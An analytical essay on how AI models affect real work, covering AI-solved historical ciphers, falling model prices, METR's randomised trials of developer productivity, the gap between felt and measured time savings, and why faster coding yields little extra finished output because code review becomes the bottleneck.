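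Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and paying users got access over the following week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). By mid-October, Tomokiyo was saying that AI had broken most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*).

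Many of the solvers were not codebreakers. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave Astra one prompt and an image of a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809, and had the answer six hours later (Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*). Another user asked Astra to try to break any of the unsolved messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to the site's account, quoted in Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), Astra picked the most promising message and guessed that it contained a place name, Rosenow, written twice. It then wrote its own simulations of the Enigma machine and of the Bombe, the device that wartime codebreakers used to test such guesses, and found the key. Because Astra wrote this software itself, better codebreaking software can't explain its success. Actu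 Alt Plus' *Enigma : le message qui résistait depuis 2005 cassé en deux jours* (2026) reported that the message had resisted attack since 2005 and took Astra two days, though twelve others remained unbroken.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Geby Jaff, who spent months trying to get leading models to solve a historical cipher, with no verified success until Fable 5.1 (Jaff, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*). Fable chose a puzzle by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart, made up of two lines of 32 numbers, and solved it in 44 minutes. The book containing the puzzle has 32 numbered paragraphs. Each number identifies a word in the corresponding paragraph, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II. Commenters on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) pointed to a supposed refutation and questioned where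 the cipher appears in the original 1653 edition, but a wrong method seems unlikely to produce a rhyming couplet.

Jaff's own explanation gives less support to the threshold view. He thinks other models might also have solved this cipher, and that Fable's real achievement was noticing that it was unusually easy. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* found that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, could already do most of the work on old postcards with simple ciphers. In July 2026, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the modern schemes with known practical weaknesses in CryptanalysisBench, according to Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*. The models may have learned some of those attacks from published work, but nobody had published the answers to Tomokiyo's list.

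Earlier models may have given up too soon, or perhaps nobody asked them to try. Anthropic researchers looking for weaknesses in modern encryption that summer complained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and needed a lot of prompting (Willison, 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*). Jaff encouraged Fable by telling it to read about the mathematical problems it had solved. Imitation also played a part. Frode Weierud, who runs the Enigma website, said news of Astra's success had inspired someone to break a second message with Claude Opus 5. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model from early 2026 the same ciphers and encouragement, but no access to the web, where the solutions now are.

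Even if the new models deserve all the credit, ciphers are a test of capability more than of reliability. A correct solution to a long message is almost impossible to mistake. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s how to estimate the length at which only one key is likely to produce readable text:

length ≈ log₂(number of keys) / redundancy per letter.

A simple substitution cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, or 88 bits, and English has roughly 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so about 28 letters are enough to determine the solution. Church's letter, at two dozen lines, was much longer than that. A wrong answer wastes only computing time, so the user can keep trying. If a model solves a cipher on 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50. A model could therefore have solved much of the list even if it failed on most attempts. Little of the list was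 solved before September, so either the earlier models' chances were close to zero or few people tried using them on it.

Historians also use AI for work in which it often makes mistakes. The Straits Times reports that a system trained on the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris has transcribed 14,600 pages of Latin, getting between 88% and 94% of the characters right. If the errors are independent, it gets a six-letter word entirely right only 46% to 69% of the time. Julie Claustre, who leads the project, says doing the job by hand would take several decades. A misspelt word does little harm to someone searching thousands of pages for mentions of abandoned children, so the required reliability is low.

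### Falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. People might therefore start using a model for a task because it has become cheap enough, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

For much office work, the price of the model is too small to matter. In the earlier example, the person costs $100, the check $30 and the model $2. Cutting the model's price 13-fold lowers the success rate at which assistance breaks even from 32% to only about 30%.

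Price matters far more for agents that work for hours. In the freelance test, if Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on a $200 project and checking the result cost $10, it would need to succeed 80% of the time to break even. After a 13-fold fall in price, the same run would cost less than $12 and the break-even success rate would be 11%. Fable 5's success rate was 15.8%. A year of falling prices could make an unchanged model worth trying on such work, provided that a $10 check caught the roughly five in six attempts that fail.

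A halt in training would probably slow the fall in prices, though. Developers often cut prices by training a smaller model that matches an older one's benchmark score, and a halt might prevent that, depending on how widely it applied. Cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running the same model would still help lower prices.

Falling prices can't explain the ciphers. At Epoch's rate of decline, prices would have fallen by only about a tenth in the two weeks after the September releases, and Astra was not cheap. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) lists it for business customers and for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. In coding, lower prices probably helped. At the same rate, they would have fallen a little over threefold between September 2025 and March 2026, while Claude Code's commits rose 14-fold. To account for all of that growth,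 each halving of the price would have had to multiply use by almost five.

### How typical coding is

Coding is an unusually good fit for AI agents. Tests catch many errors before a person looks at the work, though they miss whatever nobody thought to test for, such as many security flaws. Programmers can limit the damage from a mistake by restoring an earlier version. They also build the tools they use. Claude Code began as an Anthropic engineer's internal experiment, and a programmer whose agent lacks access to some system can often write the missing connection the same day, while an accountant usually has to wait for a software supplier.

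Work that depends on taste has changed less. Patel can't use a test suite to check whether a clip is funny, and even GPT-6 couldn't replace his video editor. His case is the reverse of the ciphers, because he was willing to use AI but much better models still weren't good enough.

Even among programmers, use varies widely. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae. For the software industry as a whole, Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. The two figures cover different dates and use different methods, and Anthropic's engineers can use models that nobody else has. But some of the gap must be due to diffusion, because Anthropic's staff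 know the tools better than anyone and have strong reasons to use them.

Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) argues that agents produce many apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written, so human programmers may be writing about as much code as before, even if agents write a high share of the total. This matters for estimating the backlog because a new use can appear without replacing any existing work.

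The growth of coding agents on public GitHub seems to have slowed in the second half of 2026. Amplifying's index of coding agents (2026) found signs of an agent in 21% of the newest pull requests at the end of August. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gave the same figure in early November, and its count on 1 December was 17.8%. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out between the August and December counts.

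These are snapshots of between 600 and 1,990 pull requests, so differences of a few points mean little. They also miss a lot of use. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), Claude Code accounts for 83% of the output that can be attributed to an agent, yet OpenAI's Codex had higher weekly demand, at 10.9 million against Claude Code's 8.2 million. Programmers may also have given the new models harder tasks without submitting more pull requests. Still, if each better model brought a visible jump in use, one should have appeared that autumn. Most programmers who wanted an agent for this kind of work may already have had a good enough one by the summer.

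## Felt and measured gains in productivity

Programmers who increasingly hand their work to agents evidently think the tools help. They could be mistaken, because they don't do the same job both with and without AI, so they can't see how long it would have taken the other way. Most figures for time saved come from asking people to guess. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the times. A few trials have also recorded what people expected or believed, and in the most famous one, participants thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

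### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects, which they had known for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Because the developers had defined the jobs beforehand, AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

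The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On 136 of them, they were allowed to use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

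To get the 19%, the researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The change in time is e^β − 1. Simply dividing one average by the other gives a slowdown of 34%, because the tasks on the AI side happened to be somewhat harder, and F corrects for that.

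The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial only just rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. It is much stronger evidence that the developers' beliefs were wrong, because even if the true slowdown was 2%, they were off by 22 percentage points. Bad timekeeping doesn't explain the result. The developers logged their own hours, but where the researchers could check the logs against screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the logs 24%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

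### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Three concern the setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, the code was large and complicated, and much of what they knew about it was not written down. One developer said that AI often acted like a new contributor to the project. There was some evidence that AI slowed developers down most on the kinds of task they had done before.

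The fourth explanation is low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. The break-even formula for assistance shows how this can slow developers down. If 44% of the suggestions are usable, AI saves time only when prompting, waiting and checking take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand, and less still if the accepted code needs tidying. Someone who can write a change from memory will often be faster without AI, even on a project where it might easily save a newcomer time.

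The fifth explanation for the slowdown is over-optimism. The developers could stop using AI whenever they liked, so a lasting slowdown suggests that they misjudged its effect on their speed or had another reason to keep using it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues doubt that developers kept using AI only because they were wrong about speed. A developer who finishes in 119 minutes and feels fresher than after 100 minutes of unaided work has gained something, though an employer who measures only hours will miss that gain.

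The researchers warned against applying their result to new projects, unfamiliar code, or later models. The result is now out of date, because today's models can complete far longer tasks than those of early 2025.

An older trial of GitHub Copilot shows that people can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares it with METR's trial. Freelance programmers all wrote the same simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. In METR's trial, participants were 19% slower but estimated a gain of 20%, so the estimates in the two trials were fairly close together even though the measured effects were far apart. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, but if people tend to report a gain of about a quarter whatever happened, their reports are a poor guide to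 how large the gain was.

### The second trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the effect on productivity. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Many of the developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
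|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with AI having made no difference. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. The gap between +19% and −18% is a little over twice its standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent, so it probably isn't due to chance alone.

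METR nevertheless calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster developers had become, and believes the true speedup was probably larger. Its main reason is that some developers refused to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't speed up the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer holds back the four, the trial will measure no saving. One participant admitted to leaving out jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

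Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI came out too short. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how many hours a task had taken.

METR's argument that the true gain was larger depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with, and such judgements were badly wrong in the first trial. A developer's refusal to work without AI shows how strongly they believe in it, not how much time it saves. METR is probably still right, since it is much harder to confuse two hours with 20 hours than 80 minutes with 119 minutes, but nobody has measured the tasks that developers held back.

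The new developers' smaller measured gain is also puzzling, because their projects included smaller and younger ones, where the explanations from the first trial suggest gains should be larger. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

### Better models or more practice?

One can read the change between the trials as the models crossing a reliability threshold. In early 2025, checking and repairing the models' code took these developers more time than the code saved. By the end of the year, better models had reduced the repairs enough to save time overall. On this reading, the developers had no backlog of unused capability for this kind of work in early 2025, and using the same models more would have slowed them down further.

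The other explanation is that developers learned to use the tools, but the first trial gives this only limited support. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But another participant, whom AI had slowed down, then told the researchers that he had under-reported his experience, which was over 100 hours. With both counted, the advantage fell to roughly zero.

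That is evidence against quick learning, but only weak evidence about skills that take a year to develop. The software had also changed, from an editor with AI features to agents that do more of the work on their own. If practice and new software caused the change, the models of early 2025 had a backlog of unused capability. To separate these causes, someone would have to give experienced users of today's agents a model from early 2025 and time them again.

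### METR's survey

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

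Speed and value differ because people take on jobs that they would never have bothered with otherwise. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week. The week's work would then have taken

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

weeks without AI. But without AI the researcher wouldn't have built the website, and its value may be slight.

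Working three times as fast cuts the time a task takes by 67%, far more than the second trial measured. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the groups, dates and questions differ and the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. The answers about the past are more informative. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. METR notes that this roughly matches what the developers in that trial believed about their speed, but those developers, the only group whose work METR had timed, were wrong.

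METR warns that survey results "are not necessarily grounded in reality". Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the first trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

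### Outside software

The same gap appears in everyday tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave American adults 24 short tasks, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Another group did the tasks, and some of them, chosen at random, had to use the chatbot. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from zero, and the easier versions took ten seconds longer with AI. The first group predicted the times without AI well, but the tasks took twice as long with AI as they had predicted. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average.

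This gap is between forecast and result, and the researchers measured it by comparing the averages of two overlapping groups, not each person's forecast with that person's own time. The model was GPT-4o, already old by 2026, but a better one would hardly speed up a task like adding 27 and 56, since most of the delay comes from typing the question and reading the answer. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people use AI for two tasks and others work alone, and found that this brief experience with AI made people's judgement worse. Those who had used it went on to choose it for 44.5% of tasks, against 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

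Medicine offers better evidence about real work. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or no scribe. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%, while DAX cut it by 1.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet doctors with DAX improved about as much as those with Nabla on surveys about workload, stress and exhaustion, so the hospital could not have told from the surveys alone which product saved time.

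Doctors' impressions of how much time they saved were also unreliable. Lobentanzer describes a non-randomized study of 252 doctors in which 86.5% thought that an AI scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. Their impressions were unrelated to the changes recorded by the computer system, although the scribes did save some time on average, and more for heavier users. Makers' claims can be even less accurate. Microsoft advertised that DAX saved five minutes per consultation, but a comparison of 99 clinicians found a saving of 46 seconds, along with more after-hours work on records.

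Other studies found that people both felt better and saved time. A second randomised trial, covered in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, found that scribes saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day and reduced exhaustion. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of more than 8,500 clinicians at five American institutions, in which those who took up scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments than colleagues who didn't. Rebecca Mishuris, who helped to lead the study, said in an announcement by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that savings of this size were unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. Doctors may also value being able to look at the patient instead of the screen, a benefit that measures of time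 saved don't capture.

Felt and measured effects also agreed in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial in which people made a fixed series of edits to a social media app's design. Those who finished the tasks were 20% faster with AI and rated the work 16% easier. As in the Copilot trial, everyone had the same well-defined job. METR's developers, whose estimates were the least accurate, worked on code they knew far better than the AI did.

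The gap between felt and measured gains also appears outside software, but its size varies too much for any single correction to make survey results accurate. Halving every reported saving would still give too high a figure for METR's first trial, and too low a figure for Copilot.

### What the reported minutes are worth

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), probably the best-known source of such figures, states that ChatGPT Enterprise users save 40 to 60 minutes a day. The 9,000 workers OpenAI surveyed estimated this saving themselves, for days when they use ChatGPT. Nobody timed them or compared them with colleagues who had no access. The report also concludes that people gain more the more deeply they use AI. Workers who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for four.

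The obvious reason for that pattern is that people use a tool more when it suits their work. Yu and colleagues' last experiment suggests another. If using AI makes people rate its speed more highly, heavy users will report larger savings even if they save no more than anyone else. The experiment lasted only minutes and used very simple tasks, so it can't show how much of OpenAI's pattern arises this way.

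Estimates of how much time British civil servants save with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, depend heavily on the method. A trial with over 20,000 of them estimated savings of 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. HMRC, the tax authority, handed out 3,000 licences at random and adjusted what people reported for uneven use and for bias in the survey responses. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* puts the result at about one hour a week. Differences between departments may explain some of the gap, and HMRC's estimate still relies on self-reports.

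Britain's Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot saved people a little time on most tasks, especially writing, but that they took longer to schedule meetings and generate images. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that this was sometimes due to people doing a task only because the tool was available. Many users noticed that they were saving time, but colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the users' productivity.

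Errors in self-reported time savings distort estimates of the backlog. Suppose the heaviest users of a tool say that they save ten hours a week and typical users say two. If typical users could learn to work like the heaviest, the backlog would seem to be eight hours per person. If both groups report twice what they save, the actual backlog is four hours, and if the heavy users exaggerate more than the rest, it is smaller still. Some of the heavy users' advantage may also come from having work that suits AI, and training would not close that part of the gap.

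Measured savings give a firmer starting point than felt ones. Doctors in the randomised scribe trial used Nabla for 29.5% of visits, and their total time on notes fell by 9.5%. If the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla cut the time per note by about a third, and using it for every visit could roughly triple the saving. The doctors probably chose the visits where it worked best, so the full saving would be smaller than that. The same calculation for DAX gives a cut of about 5% in time per note, though the true effect could easily be zero.

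## Why faster work does not always mean more output

Saving time on one task may add little to a firm's finished output, even when the saving is measured accurately. Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain on one task that shows up in finished output. If programmers write 50% more code and their company ships 10% more software, the pass-through is a fifth. Software is the best field for measuring pass-through because programmers' tools record most steps between the first line of code and the release.

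Suppose a product takes 100 days to ship: 30 for coding, 20 for review, and 50 for everything else, such as design and testing. If coding becomes three times as fast, it takes 10 days and the total falls to 80, a saving of 20%. But reviewers may need longer if there is more code or if the code is worse. If review grows from 20 days to 30, the saving shrinks to 10%, and if it grows to 40, nothing is left. In general, if coding takes a share c of the original time and becomes s times as fast, and the extra review takes a share r of the original time, the new total is

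1 − c + c/s + r

times the old one. With no extra review, even instant coding would save only 30%.

This assumes that people can move between steps as needed. If only one person may approve changes and is already fully booked, faster coding doesn't increase output, and unreviewed changes pile up.

### From lines of code to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when undetected use of such tools was less common. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

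| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's best-known figures are a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. Each is a sum of separate estimates for different tools and different groups of developers, so nobody observed one group's commits rise by 180%. The commit figure also includes 34 percentage points from agents that work alone, for which there is no estimate of releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%, so the pass-through from commits to releases is about a fifth. The pass-through is 3% when measured from lines of code and 40% when measured from pull requests. Agents tend to write wordy code, so counting lines exaggerates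 both the original gain and the share of it that doesn't reach releases.

These percentages also give every developer equal weight. With supervised agents, the least active quarter more than tripled their commits, while the most active quarter, who write most of the code, increased theirs by 62%. Some of the increase may reflect busy spells, because people often adopt a tool when they start a new project. Adopters of Docker, a software packaging tool unrelated to AI, made 23% more commits. That increase is far too small to explain the effect of agents on commits, but it is a reason to be cautious about the smaller effects.

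To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of what the previous stage supplies and the human effort of turning it into something larger. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor G, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θG^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily extra material can make up for a lack of human effort. The autocomplete figures fit best when θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for effort. With those values, unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by at most 59%, and releases by only about 9%. The formula gives almost the same 9% for autocomplete, so by this reckoning the tools of 2022 had already produced nearly all the increase in releases possible from faster code-writing alone.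 Agents probably did better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is crude, with two parameters fitted to five numbers. It also holds human effort fixed at each stage, whereas a developer who writes code faster can spend the time saved on testing and releasing it.

More releases don't guarantee more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps also stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

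The number of successes can rise even when a larger share of attempts fail. If 40,000 new apps a month became 80,000, and the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. App stores also don't include the software that companies write for their own use.

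### Finished work inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured work at 718 firms, using records of about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams. Some firms adopted AI later than others, partly because their security and legal checks took longer, so the study compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it.

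After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete. Neither count rose by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks did not seem to get bigger either, judging by the predicted time each would take an engineer.

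This result is compatible with the GitHub data. If 40% of a 23% rise in pull requests reached finished output, output would rise by 9%, which Chen and Stratton can't rule out. Low pass-through also doesn't by itself show that AI has made review harder. If coding takes 30% of the total time and becomes 30% faster, output rises by only about 7%, even when review is no harder than before.

Firms could also have used the gain to do the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment, but their estimate for engineers is imprecise and is consistent with a cut of up to 13.8%. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or tidying old code, which is useful but doesn't count as a finished feature. Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*,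 the new version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026, and supports the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

### Reorganising or waiting for better models

One explanation for the missing output is that firms still organise their work as they did when writing code was slow. On this view, the backlog of unused capability is real, and firms will use it once they change how they plan, review and release software.

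The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the general pattern in 2021 and called it the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a technology such as electricity or computers, a firm has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and build new systems. This takes money and working hours, but official statistics mostly don't count the result as output. They therefore understate productivity while firms are investing and overstate it later, when output rises and the statistics leave out the earlier investment that made the rise possible. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

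Suppose a company takes 10 of its 100 engineers off product work for a year to build automated tests and simplify approvals, and ships 10% less that year. If it then ships 30% more than it originally did, it makes up the loss in four months. Anyone who judged the technology during the first year would call it a failure.

McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profit at first and gained later, with the largest losses at older businesses. Adopters also accumulated more half-finished goods, much as software firms accumulate unreviewed code. But the data predate ChatGPT, and a dip in productivity doesn't prove that a rise will follow, since a bad tool would also cause a dip.

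The rival explanation is that review is slow because people have to look for the model's mistakes. If so, the time spent checking limits output, and reorganising can't remove that limit as long as the work still needs checking. Getting the missing output would then require more dependable models, so it would not be part of today's backlog.

The two explanations predict different things. If poor organisation is the cause, changes should wait longer for a reviewer but pass as often as before. If errors are the cause, reviewers should send more changes back, and defects should rise where firms check less. In that case, a better model should speed up review even at a firm that alters nothing else.

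### Revisions and defects

Chen and Stratton's results on revisions favour the reliability explanation. After firms adopted agents, reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes and wrote more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that revision requests per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed about the same size. If that is right, reviewers were probably reacting to worse drafts rather than bigger ones. The article also mentions a less damaging possibility, that some firms had tightened their approval rules after outages.

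In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users of AI, and it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of it was also due to AI.

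AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision than other changes by the same author in the same month. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one, usually because something had gone wrong, fell slightly. Developers fixed more bugs in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they also added more features, to about the same extent.

The studies may disagree about revisions partly because they made different comparisons. Chen and Stratton looked at firms before and after they adopted agents, while He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with others made at the same time, so they would miss any shift that affected all code. And a reviewer who approves a change without reading it closely won't ask for revisions. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same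 period, the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

The figures on reversals are stronger evidence. If human reviewers had been catching many serious errors, reversals should have become more common when the company reduced human review. They didn't, which suggests that much of the checking had been unnecessary or that AI could do it. In that case, the company reduced its backlog of unused AI capability by reorganising.

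But reversals reveal only the problems that someone notices soon enough to undo the change. By April 2026, AI use had raised the number of bug fixes an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers had no records showing whether those bugs were old or whether AI had introduced them.

### Time spent in review

Both teams found that review had slowed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. A junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said, as quoted in Pipeline Mag, that people could make a huge number of changes quickly, "but code review was still the bottleneck". Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and he or she looked at the junior's work about once a week. The firm could shorten that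 wait by letting someone else approve changes, if it trusted them to catch mistakes.

Most of the extra delay that He and colleagues measured, though, came after review had started, so time spent queuing for a first review does not explain it. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, and drew about 9% more comments. The AI-written changes needed no more rounds of revision, so reviewers may have found the code harder to judge even when it was right. They may also have had too many reviews open at once.

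Careful review never returned to its old speed. Before the surge, 90% of the changes that a person commented on were finished within about 63 hours, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

Reviewers are checking less closely elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Compared with all changes in early 2024, reviewers by June 2026 were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 54% fewer on other changes. Wordier code would lower these rates even if people read just as carefully, so attention may have fallen less than comments did. Still, shorter review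 times in such organisations could result from less checking rather than better code.

### Before and after a model upgrade

The two studies that looked at model upgrades disagree. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Claude Code's effect on their commits declined and levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. The effect of autocomplete did not grow over several months in 2022 while the underlying model stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, drove the growing gains from agents. However, their sample ends in December 2025, so it includes only about a month of Opus 4.5.

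He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers who didn't use AI, and found no significant extra gain for users after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Their evidence suggests that gains came from deeper use instead. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and rose further as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. But heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause of it.

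The comparison with non-users is also weak. By the time Opus 4.6 came out, few developers were still working without AI. About a third of the developers the researchers counted as never having used AI had written at least one change that the company labelled as AI-made. If better models helped both groups, for example through the AI reviewers, the comparison would not show the benefit. The general rise in output in early 2026, which He and colleagues could not explain, came soon after Opus 4.5.

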